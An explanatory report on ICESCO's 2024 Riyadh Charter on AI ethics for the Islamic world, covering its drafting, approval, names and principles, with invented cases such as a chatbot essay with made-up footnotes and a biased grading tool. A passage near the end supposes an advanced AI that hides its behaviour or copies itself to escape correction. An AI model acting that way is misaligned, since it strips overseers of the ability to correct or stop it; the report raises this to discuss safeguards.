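# The Principles of the 2024 Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World

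## What the Riyadh Charter is and how it was written

The Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World is a statement of ethical principles for building, using and governing AI. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental organisation with 53 member states, launched it on 11 September 2024 together with a Saudi government agency, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). The charter consists of a preface, a preamble, principles and a list of recommendations. The principles cover AI systems, the people who make and use them, and the institutions in charge of them. ICESCO presents the charter as based on Islamic values.

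ICESCO is roughly to the Islamic world what UNESCO is to the United Nations. Its founding conference met in Fez in 1982, and its headquarters are in Rabat. Its parent body is the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc of 57 states. Under its constitution, printed in ICESCO's *Charter and Statutes of the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the highest organ is a General Conference of ministers or heads of national commissions, which normally meets every four years. An Executive Council with one representative from each member state operates between those meetings. A permanent staff, the General Directorate, works under a Director-General. The current Director-General, Salim AlMalik, was Saudi Arabia's candidate, as ICESCO (2026) noted when the members re-elected him.

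In its press release on the launch, SDAIA describes itself as Saudi Arabia's national reference for data and AI initiatives. It published its own AI ethics principles in August 2022, two years before the charter, and it runs the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, where the charter was launched.

An ethics charter sets out principles but has no legal force, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, or a law, which a country's courts enforce. It depends on persuasion, training, and other people writing its principles into binding rules. Such documents have multiplied since 2017, and ICESCO took several as models, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. ICESCO describes the kind of charter it had in mind as "pedagogical and awareness-raising". ICESCO's constitution is also called a charter, but it does bind its members.

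### The motive, and a figure of 2%

The fullest public account of the project is ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for a conference of education ministers in Muscat three weeks after the launch. In its preface AlMalik gives a figure to show why the matter is urgent: by 2030 the Islamic world will receive only 2% of the total global benefits of AI, although projections make it the largest community in the world by 2070. AlMalik had put the same worry historically at a workshop that July. The region, he said, had overlooked Gutenberg's printing press in 1455 and should not make that mistake again with AI. (ICESCO's other reason for writing a charter, that existing ones neglect the values of the Islamic world, is a separate argument and does not depend on any forecast.)

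The 2% appears to be a figure for the Middle East, not the Islamic world. A footnote in ICESCO's concept note for the July workshop, *IWAIC Regional Workshop Asia & Middle East Regions* (2024), traces it to a 2018 report by the consultancy PwC on the potential impact of AI in the Middle East. That region excludes ICESCO's members in sub-Saharan Africa, as well as Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, which the concept note also lists as member states. If the Middle East alone were to receive 2%, the Islamic world should receive somewhat more, since it includes most of the Middle East and many other countries. The 2% is therefore not a sound estimate for ICESCO's membership, though the underlying worry is still reasonable, because even twice that share would be small for so many people.

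ICESCO is also inconsistent about what the 2% measures. In the preface to its conference paper, and again in a list of early findings, the figure is a share of AI's benefits, given as a warning about the future. Between the two, the paper uses it for the Islamic world's contribution to the global AI market, as AlMalik did in his Muscat speech, which is on ICESCO's workshop page. These are different quantities, since a hospital that diagnoses patients better with an imported system benefits from AI without selling any. In both the market passage and the speech, ICESCO treats the estimate as several years old and as preceding the region's recent progress, so the market forecast may already be out of date.

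### From the mandate to the launch

The project began when the Executive Council met in Rabat on 23 and 24 December 2022 and adopted an outline for a "Draft Charter of Artificial Intelligence and Metaverse". The metaverse, then a popular idea, referred to shared virtual worlds in which people would work, study and meet. The Council told ICESCO to prepare a charter that would include "Metaverse issues". The finished text was to go to the Executive Council and then to the General Conference "for adoption and approval". Member states were to support the charter only after both bodies had adopted it.

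As the work went on, the metaverse dropped out of the charter's title. ICESCO still wrote in October 2024 of covering virtual reality alongside AI, but its summary of the finished charter's principles and recommendations contains nothing specific to virtual worlds.

ICESCO first hired an outside expert to work with its staff on a preliminary study. They compared international and national documents on AI ethics and produced a report on how an Islamic charter might be drawn up. On 14 and 15 September 2023, ICESCO held two workshops with specialists in AI, policy and foresight (the systematic study of possible futures). Participants worked through scenarios of how AI might affect education, science and culture. The workshops also trained the ICESCO staff who would run the regional consultations.

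The Executive Council approved a progress report at its next session, in Jeddah in January 2024, and stressed that the charter should fit with other international and regional texts. On 15 May 2024, AlMalik and two of his directors presented the project in Riyadh at a meeting ICESCO organised with SDAIA and the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

The actual drafting seems to have started only after that. The first regional workshop, for Asia and the Middle East, took place in Muscat on 2 and 3 July 2024. Oman's University of Technology and Applied Sciences, which also houses an ICESCO research chair on AI ethics, hosted it. Officials, academics and other experts from 23 member states attended. The university's vice chancellor said the aim was to produce a preliminary draft, and AlMalik told participants that the day marked "the genesis" of the project. The second workshop, for Africa and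 Latin America (Guyana and Suriname belong to the OIC), followed on 29 and 30 August at the Rabat campus of Mohammed VI Polytechnic University. ICESCO does not say how many states attended. The speakers included the chair of a Moroccan parliamentary working group on AI and Abdulrahman Habib, SDAIA's deputy chief strategy officer.

The launch came twelve days after the Rabat workshop closed. ICESCO's conference paper covers those twelve days in one sentence, which credits SDAIA with an "invaluable contribution" to finalising the charter. It does not specify which passages SDAIA wrote or altered. From the timing, one can guess that the experts from Asia and the Middle East, whose workshop was ten weeks before the launch, had a real chance to shape the text, while those in Rabat were probably commenting on a nearly finished version.

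AlMalik announced the charter on 11 September at the third Global AI Summit. In its statement the next day, ICESCO (2024) thanked the Omani and Moroccan universities, the Saudi National Commission for Education, Culture and Science, and experts from various member states. A Saudi agency helped finish the text and hosted the launch. Unlike the earlier titles, the final one includes the name of the Saudi capital.

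### Who approved it

After the public launch, the charter went to the Executive Council at its 45th session in Tunis on 26 February 2025. Kais Hammami, who directs ICESCO's centre for foresight and AI, presented it. ICESCO (2025) reports that the Council endorsed the charter, along with amendments to the staff regulations and the rules of a compensation fund, but gives no vote count or attendance figure. Its report on the opening also gives no attendance figure, mentioning only representatives of the member states, ministers, ambassadors and other guests (ICESCO, 2025).

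The number 53 comes from the Saudi Press Agency, the Kingdom's official news service. Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025), published on 2 March, relays the agency's report that 53 member states approved the charter unanimously, with every member in attendance. The abstract of the charter's 2026 reprint repeats the number and places the session in March, probably because the news report's date was mistaken for the meeting's.

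The claim that all 53 member states approved the charter unanimously rests on one news agency. It could well be right, since every member has a seat on the Council and nothing in ICESCO's account contradicts it. But the figure could also have come from the number of seats on the Council, and not every state attends every ICESCO meeting. When the General Conference held an emergency session on the organisation's finances in September 2026, 40 states took part, even though delegates could join by video (ICESCO, 2026). The present evidence shows that the Council endorsed the charter, and no one has reported an objection. Council members are specialists in education, science or culture whom their states nominate, and their endorsement does not commit any parliament.

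The General Conference was the second body in the 2022 mandate, and its first ordinary session after the launch was the fifteenth. Saudi Arabia had hoped to host the session in 2025 (Arab News, *Saudi education commission announces bid to host 2025 ICESCO conference*, 2024), and the Council accepted its offer in Tunis, but the Conference met in Kazan, Russia, in May 2026. The business ICESCO announced beforehand included applications for observer status, reports on past activities, and the strategic plan and budget up to 2029, but not the charter. Afterwards, ICESCO (2026) reported that the delegates had approved "all documents and recommendations", including the Executive Council's report on its work since the previous session.

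The mandate asked the Conference to adopt the charter's text, which is different from approving a report that the Council had endorsed it. One could argue that this approval amounted to adoption, since the endorsement falls within the period the report covers, but it would be a weak form of adoption. Any separate decision by the delegates should be among the resolutions that ICESCO's *The 15th Session of the General Conference* (2026) lists for the session. ICESCO's announcements from Kazan mention no such decision, and its announcement of the emergency session that September concerns only money.

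Under ICESCO's constitution, a state that approves an agreement or recommendation adopted by the General Conference must submit it to its competent national authorities within a year. An endorsement by the Council does not create this obligation, and neither does the agreement that ICESCO and SDAIA signed on 15 December 2025. ICESCO (2025) describes it as an agreement "to adopt and implement" the charter, but its only parties are the two bodies that had launched the charter.

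### Names and published texts

The charter has gone by at least seven names in English, so readers who search for only one will miss much of the material that uses the others.

| Date | Name | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Draft Charter of Artificial Intelligence and Metaverse | The Executive Council's mandate |
| July to October 2024 | Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter (IWAIC) | Concept note and conference paper by ICESCO |
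| September 2024 | Riyadh AI Ethics Charter for the Islamic World | Launch statement by ICESCO |
| February 2025 | Riyadh AI Charter for the Islamic World | Account of the Tunis session by ICESCO |
| March 2025 | Riyadh Charter for Artificial Intelligence in the Islamic World | Arab News |
| December 2025 | Riyadh Charter on AI Ethics in the Islamic World | Announcement of the agreement with SDAIA by ICESCO |
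| 2026 | Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World | Journal reprint |

These names all refer to one project, and those from September 2024 onwards refer to one finished text. The earlier names need more care. The concept note for the Muscat workshop confidently describes what the charter "underlines" and "advocates" on schooling, work or the environment, but those passages describe a plan, since the workshop's purpose was to produce a first draft.

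The Riyadh Charter is separate from the Riyadh Declaration, which Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) announced in December 2024, when Riyadh hosted the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. MCIT's *Riyadh Declaration* is addressed to the world at large and covers digital identity and online safety as well as AI. Its preamble states that it is not legally binding. The Jeddah Declaration of 2024, on AI governance and human rights, is also a separate document. It comes from the OIC's human rights commission, and ICESCO lists it among the texts it drew on.

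The charter is available as ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) in *The Journal of Social Encounters*, an open-access journal based at two colleges in Minnesota. It is nine pages long, and its licence lets anyone share it non-commercially, but not in altered form. ICESCO's conference paper is public in English and Arabic, with the Arabic version titled *ميثاق الذكاء الاصطناعي للعالم الإسلامي* (2024). The paper is longer than the charter, but most of it is history and justification. It summarises the principles in a sentence or two per group.

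## The principles for AI systems

The charter's principles cover AI systems, humans and institutions, and ICESCO warns against confusing the three. Suppose that a bank's software rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode. The software is unfair, the employee who put it to use without testing it was careless, and the bank is at fault if it offers no way to appeal. Each fault needs its own remedy, because correcting the software would not help the applicant it has already rejected, and training the employee would not create an appeals process.

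ICESCO arranges the principles in four groups:

| Group | Principles | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Overarching | Relevance, resilience, precautionary prudence | Any use of AI |
| Design | Human dignity, fairness, well-being, solidarity | AI systems |
| Conduct | Wisdom, responsibility, competence, reliability | People who develop or use AI |
| Governance | Human control, accountability, redress and compensation | Institutions |

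ICESCO says that some principles apply to one kind of entity and others to several, but its summary does not specify which entities each principle applies to. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from how ICESCO describes each group. The table lists fourteen principles and omits a fifteenth, truth and authenticity, which ICESCO calls a cornerstone of the charter but does not place in any group.

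The groups also do not distinguish between public and private uses of AI. ICESCO had listed this omission as a weakness of existing charters and promised guidelines that would vary with the setting and the type of user, but its summary of the finished principles includes no such guidelines.

### Relevance, resilience and precautionary prudence

ICESCO explains in one sentence that the three overarching principles are meant to ensure that AI meets society's needs, adapts when conditions change, and is introduced cautiously enough to avoid unintended harm. The explanation is brief, so what each principle would require of a real system is partly a matter of interpretation.

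Relevance means that a system should meet a real need in society. An education ministry considering an AI tutor would first have to identify the problem, such as a shortage of mathematics teachers in rural schools, and then show that the tutor would help with it. Even a tutor that worked perfectly would fail this test if the real problem were that pupils could not get to school. ICESCO's Arabic term, *mula'ama*, means suitability or fit, which is slightly broader than "relevance". For example, a tutor that speaks only English may address a real shortage but still not suit the pupils.

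Relevance seems to be a test for the start of a project, before coding begins. Elsewhere in the conference paper, ICESCO mentions "ethical preconditions" for AI development projects alongside the principles of conduct and governance, and relevance is the most obvious candidate for such a precondition.

ICESCO explains resilience in terms of adapting, and its Arabic term, *muruna*, is the ordinary word for flexibility. In English, resilience usually means withstanding shocks, such as a power cut or a cyberattack. For the tutor, ICESCO's principle would mean that the ministry can update it when the curriculum changes, and that someone checks whether it still works well after pupils' needs have shifted. ICESCO also wants government policy to be "adaptable and resilient to future changes", so the principle may also cover the rules around a system.

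Precautionary prudence means acting carefully while a system's effects are still unknown. The ministry could try the tutor in twenty schools, compare the results with those of similar schools, and expand only if the pupils had learned more. Resilience also deals with an uncertain future, but a system can have one without the other. A tutor that engineers can update overnight is resilient, but sending it untested to every school would be imprudent. A ministry might also spend two years carefully testing a tutor that stops working the first time a textbook changes.

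The principle could mean that no AI may be used until its makers have proved it safe, or only that safeguards must be in proportion to the possible harm. The second, milder reading fits ICESCO's position better. ICESCO's formula presupposes that AI will come into use, and the preface to its conference paper warns about falling behind. Stopping most projects until the evidence was complete would work against the main reason ICESCO gives for having a charter.

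The Arabic text differs slightly here. In English and French, people should introduce AI with caution, but in Arabic they should apply the principles themselves in a considered way. This is probably a translation mistake. Taken literally, the Arabic wording would turn a limit on AI into advice on how to use the charter.

### Dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity

The four design principles are values that AI systems should respect and strengthen. ICESCO's one example for the whole group is that AI systems should promote inclusion and social justice, so that marginalised groups share in the benefits. ICESCO does not define the values separately.

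Human dignity and well-being often favour the same design, but they conflict when a system helps people in a way that humiliates them. A camera in a care home bathroom might improve well-being by detecting falls and saving lives, but most residents would find it degrading. Designers who took dignity seriously would look for another method, such as a floor sensor that records no images.

Well-being is also close to relevance. According to ICESCO, the preamble puts the well-being of society at the forefront of AI development and treats AI as a tool for the common good. Relevance concerns the need a system is meant to meet, while well-being covers everything the system does to people's lives, including side effects. An AI companion for isolated old people meets a real need, but it harms their well-being if it leads them to stop seeing their neighbours. SDAIA's *أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024),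 a guide to AI ethics for executives, warns that heavy reliance on AI may cut people off from those around them and cause them to lose social skills.

For fairness, SDAIA's guide is much more detailed than ICESCO's summary, and it gives some idea of what the principle could mean in practice. A fair system, in the guide, is free of bias and discrimination throughout its life and distributes benefits and opportunities justly. Developers have to look for unfairness in four places:

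- the data, which should represent the people affected
- the design of the model, which should not use unjustified correlations
- the way the team builds the system
- the results, which should not have unfair effects on people's lives

The guide also recommends measuring discrimination, for instance with the adverse impact ratio. This is the rate at which one group gets a favourable result, divided by the rate for another group. Suppose that software for awarding scholarships selects 30 of 100 rural applicants and 60 of 100 urban ones. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, so a rural applicant is half as likely to be selected. Developers can use the ratio to decide where to look for discrimination, but a low ratio does not prove that the software is unfair, because the two groups might differ in some way that matters for the scholarship.

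If they find and correct a fault, bringing the ratio up to 1, the software then treats all its applicants alike. But pupils in villages without internet access never applied, so they are in neither group of 100 and do not affect the ratio. The principle of solidarity would cover them. It would be a reason to accept applications on paper, or for a richer member state to share its software with a poorer one. ICESCO writes that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a privileged few" and lists the disparities between its member countries among its early findings, though it does not spell out these measures under solidarity.

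Fairness and solidarity overlap. SDAIA's definition of fairness already includes the distribution of benefits, and ICESCO's example about marginalised groups would illustrate either principle. But ICESCO's preliminary study listed the two separately, so it is reasonable to look for a difference. The study classed both as principles that only some of the existing documents contain, which seems right for solidarity but doubtful for fairness. SDAIA's guide follows five principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, and one of them is "human values and justice". According to the guide, the G20 and 42 other countries have endorsed the five.

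### Truth and authenticity

ICESCO presents truth and authenticity as a new ethical standard for AI that goes beyond transparency and explainability. Under this standard, AI should contribute "meaningfully to human knowledge and progress" and safeguard the integrity of intellectual work.

SDAIA defines transparency and explainability separately in its guide. Transparency means telling people that an organisation uses AI in a decision, what the system is for, which data it uses, and what is known of its logic. A chatbot should identify itself as a machine, and its developers should keep records of where the training data came from and who made each change. Explainability means showing in simple terms how a system reached a particular result. If a full explanation is impossible, for example because the method is a trade secret, the guide accepts a general account of the system's purpose or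 of the factors most likely to have affected the result.

Both are duties to inform, and an organisation can fulfil them fully with a system whose output is false. A medical chatbot could announce that it is an AI, publish its data sources, and show which passages led it to recommend a dose, and the dose could still be wrong. The principle of truth and authenticity adds a requirement on the content itself. In practice, a research assistant that met it would cite only documents that exist, report their contents accurately, and tell the user when it had found no evidence.

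Truth and authenticity is the only one of the fifteen principles that is specifically about knowledge, whereas fairness or dignity would be needed in any field, from banking to policing. The principle makes the most sense in light of the scope ICESCO chose for the charter. ICESCO works in education, science and culture, and sees knowledge as what they have in common. It therefore reduced the task to the question of when it is ethical to use AI and virtual reality to produce, transmit and share knowledge.

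If the principle applies only where people use AI to produce or pass on knowledge, it does not cover spam filters or programs that schedules buses. These contribute nothing to human knowledge, but it would be absurd to call them unethical for that reason. Fiction is a harder case, because culture is within ICESCO's remit and a novel that an AI helped to write consists largely of false statements. The sensible reading is that the requirement of truth applies to what a work presents as fact, but ICESCO's summary does not include that qualification.

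A more serious problem is who decides what is true. Settling a dispute between historians is much harder than checking whether a book exists. A government could use a duty of truth to make developers suppress accounts it dislikes. ICESCO states that the charter is not an attempt to infringe academic, industrial or commercial freedom, which counts against such a use, but it names nobody to judge disputed cases and gives no test for them. The principle is safest and most useful when people apply it to things anyone can verify, such as quotations, dates and sources.

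ICESCO makes honesty about knowledge a principle in its own right, alongside fairness and dignity, instead of leaving it as a technical property of good software. This is more a change of emphasis than a new standard, since scholars have always had to cite real sources and many people would class a chatbot's fabrications as a reliability problem. The change is still useful for an organisation that works with schools and universities.

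### Authenticity or originality

The name of the principle varies, even among English sources. The English conference paper uses "truth and authenticity", while ICESCO's *Charte de l’intelligence artificielle du Monde Islamique* (2024), the French version of the same paper, uses "vérité et originalité". ICESCO's English account of the launch, *At the Global AI Summit* (2024), uses "truth and originality", but Gulf Times' *ISESCO announces launch of Riyadh Charter on ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the same statement with "truth and authenticity".

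The Arabic explains the variation. ICESCO calls the principle *al-haqiqa wal-asala*. *Haqiqa* is truth. *Asala* comes from the word for a root or origin, and it can mean either that a thing is genuine or that it is original, so neither translation is a mistake. (In Arabic debates about culture, *asala* can also mean staying true to one's heritage. Nothing in ICESCO's explanation of the principle points to that sense.)

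The two translations would lead to different rules. An authentic work is what it purports to be, so a principle of authenticity would be aimed at forged documents, fake recordings and made-up references. It would allow a routine AI summary that is accurate and not passed off as something else. An original work is one that its author thought out and did not copy, so a principle of originality would be aimed at plagiarism and at research that only rearranges what others have written. A routine AI summary would not meet this principle, even if it were honestly labeled.

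ICESCO's explanation fits both meanings of the Arabic word. Contributing to knowledge suggests originality, because a copy adds nothing, while the integrity of intellectual work covers both forgery and plagiarism. In its launch statement, ICESCO also expressed concern about the originality of research, so the French translators had some reason for their choice. It is therefore safest to consider both meanings and note where they lead to different conclusions.

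### An essay with invented sources

An invented case shows how the principles work together. A student assigned an essay on the Ottoman conquest of Constantinople has a chatbot write it. She hands it in with a note naming the chatbot and listing the instructions she gave it. The essay reads well, but three of its twelve footnotes cite books that do not exist.

The essay meets the transparency principle because the teacher knows that an AI wrote it and how the student went about it. It is not explainable, because the teacher cannot learn from the note why the chatbot produced these particular claims and references. But the three books would still not exist even if the teacher had a perfect explanation, such as that the chatbot had combined the names of real historians with likely titles.

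The essay fails on truth and on contributing to knowledge. It may also do some damage, because a classmate who copies a footnote will spread a false reference. The essay is mixed on authenticity, since the student has not passed it off as her own, but its footnotes look like evidence when they aren't.

Of the overarching principles, prudence counts against her, because a few minutes with a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books. Checking is her job, so the conduct principles apply too. Relevance depends on the purpose of the exercise. If it was meant to teach her to weigh historical evidence, the chatbot did the work she needed to do herself, but if the class was studying chatbot errors, the essay is an excellent example to study. Dignity and solidarity hardly apply, and fairness would matter only if some classmates had no access to a chatbot or were not allowed to use one.

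If the student then replaces the false references with real books that support the text, the essay becomes true. It is also authentic, because the note is honest and the footnotes are genuine, but it is still not the student's original work. A teacher could accept it under the English conference paper but reject it under the French version.

### Privacy, transparency and the list of seven

ICESCO names neither privacy nor transparency among the principles in the four groups, although its preliminary study had found both to be common in existing documents. It does include transparency, with responsible design, accountability and an end to discriminatory practices, among the shared values on which member states are to base their work on AI. The standard of truth and authenticity is also supposed to go beyond transparency, and so presumably includes it. The charter's principles therefore do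 seem to require people to disclose their use of AI.

Privacy has weaker support, since no named principle clearly presupposes it. However, ICESCO's launch statement lists privacy with dignity, equity and solidarity, and the design group in the conference paper differs only in having well-being instead of privacy. Most likely, privacy is one of the design principles and ICESCO left it out when it shortened them for the ministers. If not, privacy would have to come under dignity. The bathroom camera is degrading largely because it invades privacy, but it is less clear that dignity would stop a company from quietly selling pupils' test results.

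In December 2025, when ICESCO reported its agreement with SDAIA, it gave a quite different list of seven principles. It described them as "strengthening" the charter, which could mean either that the charter contains them or that they support it from outside. The table compares the seven with their nearest equivalents in the four groups.

| List of December 2025 | Nearest principle in the four groups |
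|---|---|
| Integrity and fairness | Fairness |
| Privacy and security | None by name; dignity in part |
| Reliability and safety | Precautionary prudence; reliability, but as a virtue of people |
| Transparency and explainability | None by name; truth and authenticity is meant to go further |
| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability; responsibility |
| Humanity | Human dignity |
| Social and environmental benefits | Well-being; relevance |

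The list adds privacy, security, explainability and the environment, none of which ICESCO names in the four groups. These are useful, especially security, which the charter's idea of resilience as flexibility does not obviously cover. But the list omits solidarity, resilience, wisdom, competence, human control, and redress and compensation. It also omits truth and authenticity, the one principle that ICESCO had presented as new. The division between systems, people and institutions is lost too. For example, "accountability and responsibility" combines a duty of institutions with a virtue of individuals, the kind of confusion ICESCO had warned against.

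The seven principles appear to be Saudi Arabia's national ones. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah listed the seven principles the Kingdom had adopted when UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics met in Riyadh in September 2026, in *منتدى أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي يبحث حوكمة القطاع من الرياض* (2026). The newspaper's list matches ICESCO's, except that it has "security" where ICESCO has "privacy and security". The Kingdom's principles are presumably the AI ethics principles that SDAIA published in August 2022.

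The charter's principles match the Saudi list in their pairings as well as their ideas, which suggests borrowing. Some overlap in ideas would prove little, because lists of AI principles tend to resemble one another. The pairings are stronger evidence because SDAIA itself does not always use them. Its guide for executives uses the five OECD principles, which group safety with robustness and security rather than with reliability. ICESCO's conference paper had also praised the Saudi principles, along with those of Malaysia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, but for having a governance framework that made them practical. It recommended copying that approach, which did not require copying the list. The similarity of the lists does not support the broader claim in the Saudi daily Okaz that the whole charter is a product of the Kingdom's own work on AI ethics, because the four groups in the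 conference paper look quite unlike the Saudi seven.

The choice of list affects what pupils are taught. *ISESCO calls for adoption of educational plans that integrate artificial intelligence technologies* (The Peninsula, 2026) reports that in January 2026 AlMalik called on education ministries to bring AI into their curricula together with the charter's principles. A ministry that used the list of seven would teach pupils to disclose their use of AI and protect personal data, but it would have no clear rule against the student's labelled essay. "Reliability" applies to the chatbot that invented the books, not to her decision to hand them in unchecked. "Integrity" probably doesn't cover that decision either. The Arabic word in Al-Eqtisadiah's list, *nazaha*, can mean honesty or impartiality, and its place next to "fairness" suggests impartiality.

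## What the charter asks of developers and governments

ICESCO describes the charter's four conduct principles as virtues that developers and users of AI should have. The governance principles are duties of institutions. The charter ends with recommendations, mostly about training, research and cooperation.

### Virtues for developers and users

The four virtues have distinct ordinary meanings, though ICESCO does not define each one. Competence is knowing how to do the work. A developer should be able to test a model, and a doctor who uses a diagnostic program should know which kinds of patients it tends to misdiagnose. Reliability is doing the work properly every time, including the dull parts. An engineer who knows how to check a new version for errors may still skip the check.

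Wisdom includes judging whether to do something at all. For example, a team may be able to build software that predicts which seven-year-olds will later drop out of school, but a wise team would first ask how teachers would use the predictions, and might abandon the project if teachers were likely to give up on those children. Responsibility means treating the effects of one's work as one's own concern, without waiting for a complaint. It is close to accountability, but accountability requires someone else who can demand an answer.

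The virtues apply to users as well as developers. This suits ICESCO's field, since most teachers and researchers will use AI that others built. Teachers, for example, can learn where a chatbot makes mistakes even if they can't retrain it.

ICESCO does not explain why it chose virtues over rules for this group. One likely reason is that rules about technology date quickly. A rule on checking machine translations wouldn't help someone deal with cloned voices, but a habit of being careful would. ICESCO calls the charter a dynamic framework that should evolve as AI does, and virtues need less revision than rules. Virtues also suit a charter that ICESCO wrote partly for teaching, because schools and universities can build good habits in people who will later use systems that don't exist yet.

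Virtues are very hard to check. An inspector can find out whether a company tested its software on pupils from every region, but not whether its staff are wise. Virtues also give little help to an employee whose manager wants to release a product too early, because the manager can claim to be acting wisely too. The employee could instead cite a rule against releasing anything without a signed test report, if there were one. Doctors also need good character, but they must still hold a licence. ICESCO goes too far when it writes that the conduct principles "ensure" ethical behaviour.

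### Control, accountability and redress

The first governance principle is human control over AI systems, though ICESCO's summary does not specify who should exercise it. Because this is a governance principle, the institution that uses a system presumably has to give particular employees the power to overrule it or switch it off. ICESCO also wants the communities that AI affects to take part in decisions about it. Parents, for example, would have a say before a school introduced AI software, though they would not be in charge of it.

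The charter's accountability principle covers AI's "impacts", so an institution would have to answer even for a system that worked as designed. For example, a bus-scheduling program might save money by giving rural pupils a two-hour journey. ICESCO also writes that AI should remain "accountable to human needs and objectives". This wording is loose, since software cannot pay damages or appear in court, and the people and institutions behind it have to do so instead.

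Several organisations may share the blame for a system, and ICESCO's summary has no rule for dividing it. SDAIA's National AI Risk Management Framework, an April 2026 guide for Saudi organisations, offers more help. According to *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, an organisation can pass some of the risk to others through contracts or insurance, but it keeps its own governance duties. For example, a hospital could make its supplier pay for a faulty program, but it would still have to answer to injured patients.

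ICESCO calls for mechanisms to provide redress and compensation for "any harm caused by AI technologies", with no mention of fault. It is safer to read this principle as requiring that victims have some workable route to a remedy. Taken literally, it would go further, and victims would have to prove only that AI had harmed them, not that anyone had been careless. A single sentence of summary is weak evidence for such a strong rule. ICESCO does not specify who should run the mechanisms, how quickly they should decide claims, or who should pay.

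### A grading tool that fails the wrong pupils

A hypothetical case illustrates what these principles would require in practice. An education ministry buys an AI tool to mark 50,000 school-leaving essays. The supplier trained the tool on essays from the capital, so it marks down regional vocabulary. As a result, 900 pupils fail who would have passed with a human examiner, and one of them loses her place at a nursing college.

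Competent developers would have tested the tool on essays from every region and compared its marks with those of experienced examiners. A wise official might have used it only for practice essays in the first year, where a wrong mark would not harm a pupil. A responsible employee of the supplier who noticed the odd marks would have reported them, even if marking was another team's job. If the examiners have agreed to re-mark a sample of essays by hand, they need to be reliable and check the last batch as thoroughly as the first.

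The ministry employs 25 examiners, each of whom approves 2,000 marks in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 14 seconds per essay. At that pace, they are signing off the tool's decisions without controlling them. To have real control, the examiners would need enough time to read the essays and the authority to change a mark, and a senior official would need the power to suspend the results. The ministry could reduce the load by having examiners read only the failed essays and a random sample of the rest, though they would then miss some pupils who had passed by mistake.

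When the error is discovered, the ministry blames the supplier, and the supplier replies that the ministry never asked for regional testing. Both may be right. The pupils should still be able to turn to the ministry, because it chose the tool and issued the results. The ministry can then try to recover its costs from the supplier.

Redress begins with correct marks and new certificates. Suppose only 90 of the 900 pupils appeal. If the ministry corrects only their marks, the other 810 will keep results it has good reason to think are wrong, so it ought to re-mark every essay the fault could have affected. It should also ask the nursing college to restore the lost place. If the course is already full, compensation might cover the cost of waiting a year. Redress is much easier if the ministry has set up the appeals office and kept the essays before anything goes wrong.

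ICESCO describes AI as a socio-technical system, meaning that its effects depend on people and organisations as well as on software. The case fits that description because the same biased tool would have done little harm as a practice aid, and a good appeals office would have limited the damage even in the final examination.

### Agents, weapons and loss of control

ICESCO's summary of the charter does not mention autonomous agents, military AI or loss of control over advanced systems. An autonomous agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps without asking for approval at each one. The principle of human control would cover agents but leaves difficult questions open. For example, a university that let an agent manage its research grants would still need to decide which payments required a signature, how to reverse mistaken payments, and who would monitor the agent when it gave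 work to other agents.

The charter probably omits military AI because the subject lies outside ICESCO's fields, and ICESCO criticises other organisations for writing charters that go beyond their expertise. Civilian research can still overlap with military use, as when a university laboratory develops image recognition that an army later uses to choose targets. The conduct principles would apply to the researchers, who would have to consider such uses under the principle of wisdom. But ICESCO offers no rule on whether a weapon may select a target without human approval.

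People lose control of an advanced AI system when they can no longer correct or stop it even though they want to. The charter's principle prohibits this but does not explain how to prevent it. ICESCO seems to assume that institutions can keep control by organising themselves well. That works for the grading tool, which will not resist if an official suspends it. A system that could hide its behaviour or copy itself elsewhere would also require technical tests, limits on its access to other computers, and probably a decision in advance about when to stop developing it. ICESCO's summary contains none of these measures, though precautionary prudence, one of the overarching principles, would be a reason to adopt them.

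SDAIA's 2026 framework goes somewhat further. According to Gowling WLG, the risks it covers include loss of human control, unintended behaviour and interactions between systems. However, its scoring method is poorly suited to rare disasters. Organisations rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiply the two. A catastrophe with less than a 1% chance each year scores 4 (1 × 4), which is a medium risk, and an unlikely event of medium impact gets the same score (2 × 2). Anyone using the method for a very powerful system would have to treat the worst outcomes separately.

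### The recommendations and the launch promises

ICESCO lists six recommendations at the end of the charter:

- set up AI training programmes to develop key skills
- design and run digital literacy programmes
- coordinate a network of research and development centres
- strengthen strategic foresight, with a toolbox of methods
- hold an inter-ministerial conference every year
- lead a consortium of public, private and non-governmental organisations

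Some of these are jobs for ICESCO more than for governments. A ministry can train people and teach digital literacy on its own, but a network or a consortium needs an organiser, and ICESCO has said it will lead the consortium.

The six recommendations also do little to put the governance principles into effect. They include no request for states to create an appeals body, name an official who can suspend a system, or set aside money for compensation. Training would help the ministry in the example choose a better tool, but it would not help the 900 pupils once they had failed. The yearly conference is the most natural place for states to agree on such measures, if ICESCO puts them on the agenda.

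ICESCO's conference paper adds more specific aims for education ministries. ICESCO wants them to bring AI into the curriculum, use software that adapts to each pupil's progress, and build systems of lifelong learning. Teachers and pupils should gain skills in data analysis and critical thinking, so that pupils can create technology as well as consume it. ICESCO also says that AI in schools must not reinforce bias, and it links this aim to empowering women and girls. A ministry following this aim would check whether a grading tool treats girls and boys alike before buying it.

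AlMalik announced three measures at the launch. ICESCO reports that an AI Monitoring Committee would follow progress in the field and advise policymakers using expert opinion. The consortium would help member states build the infrastructure for a digital economy. ICESCO and SDAIA would also start an initiative to train 25,000 young people in AI science and its applications.

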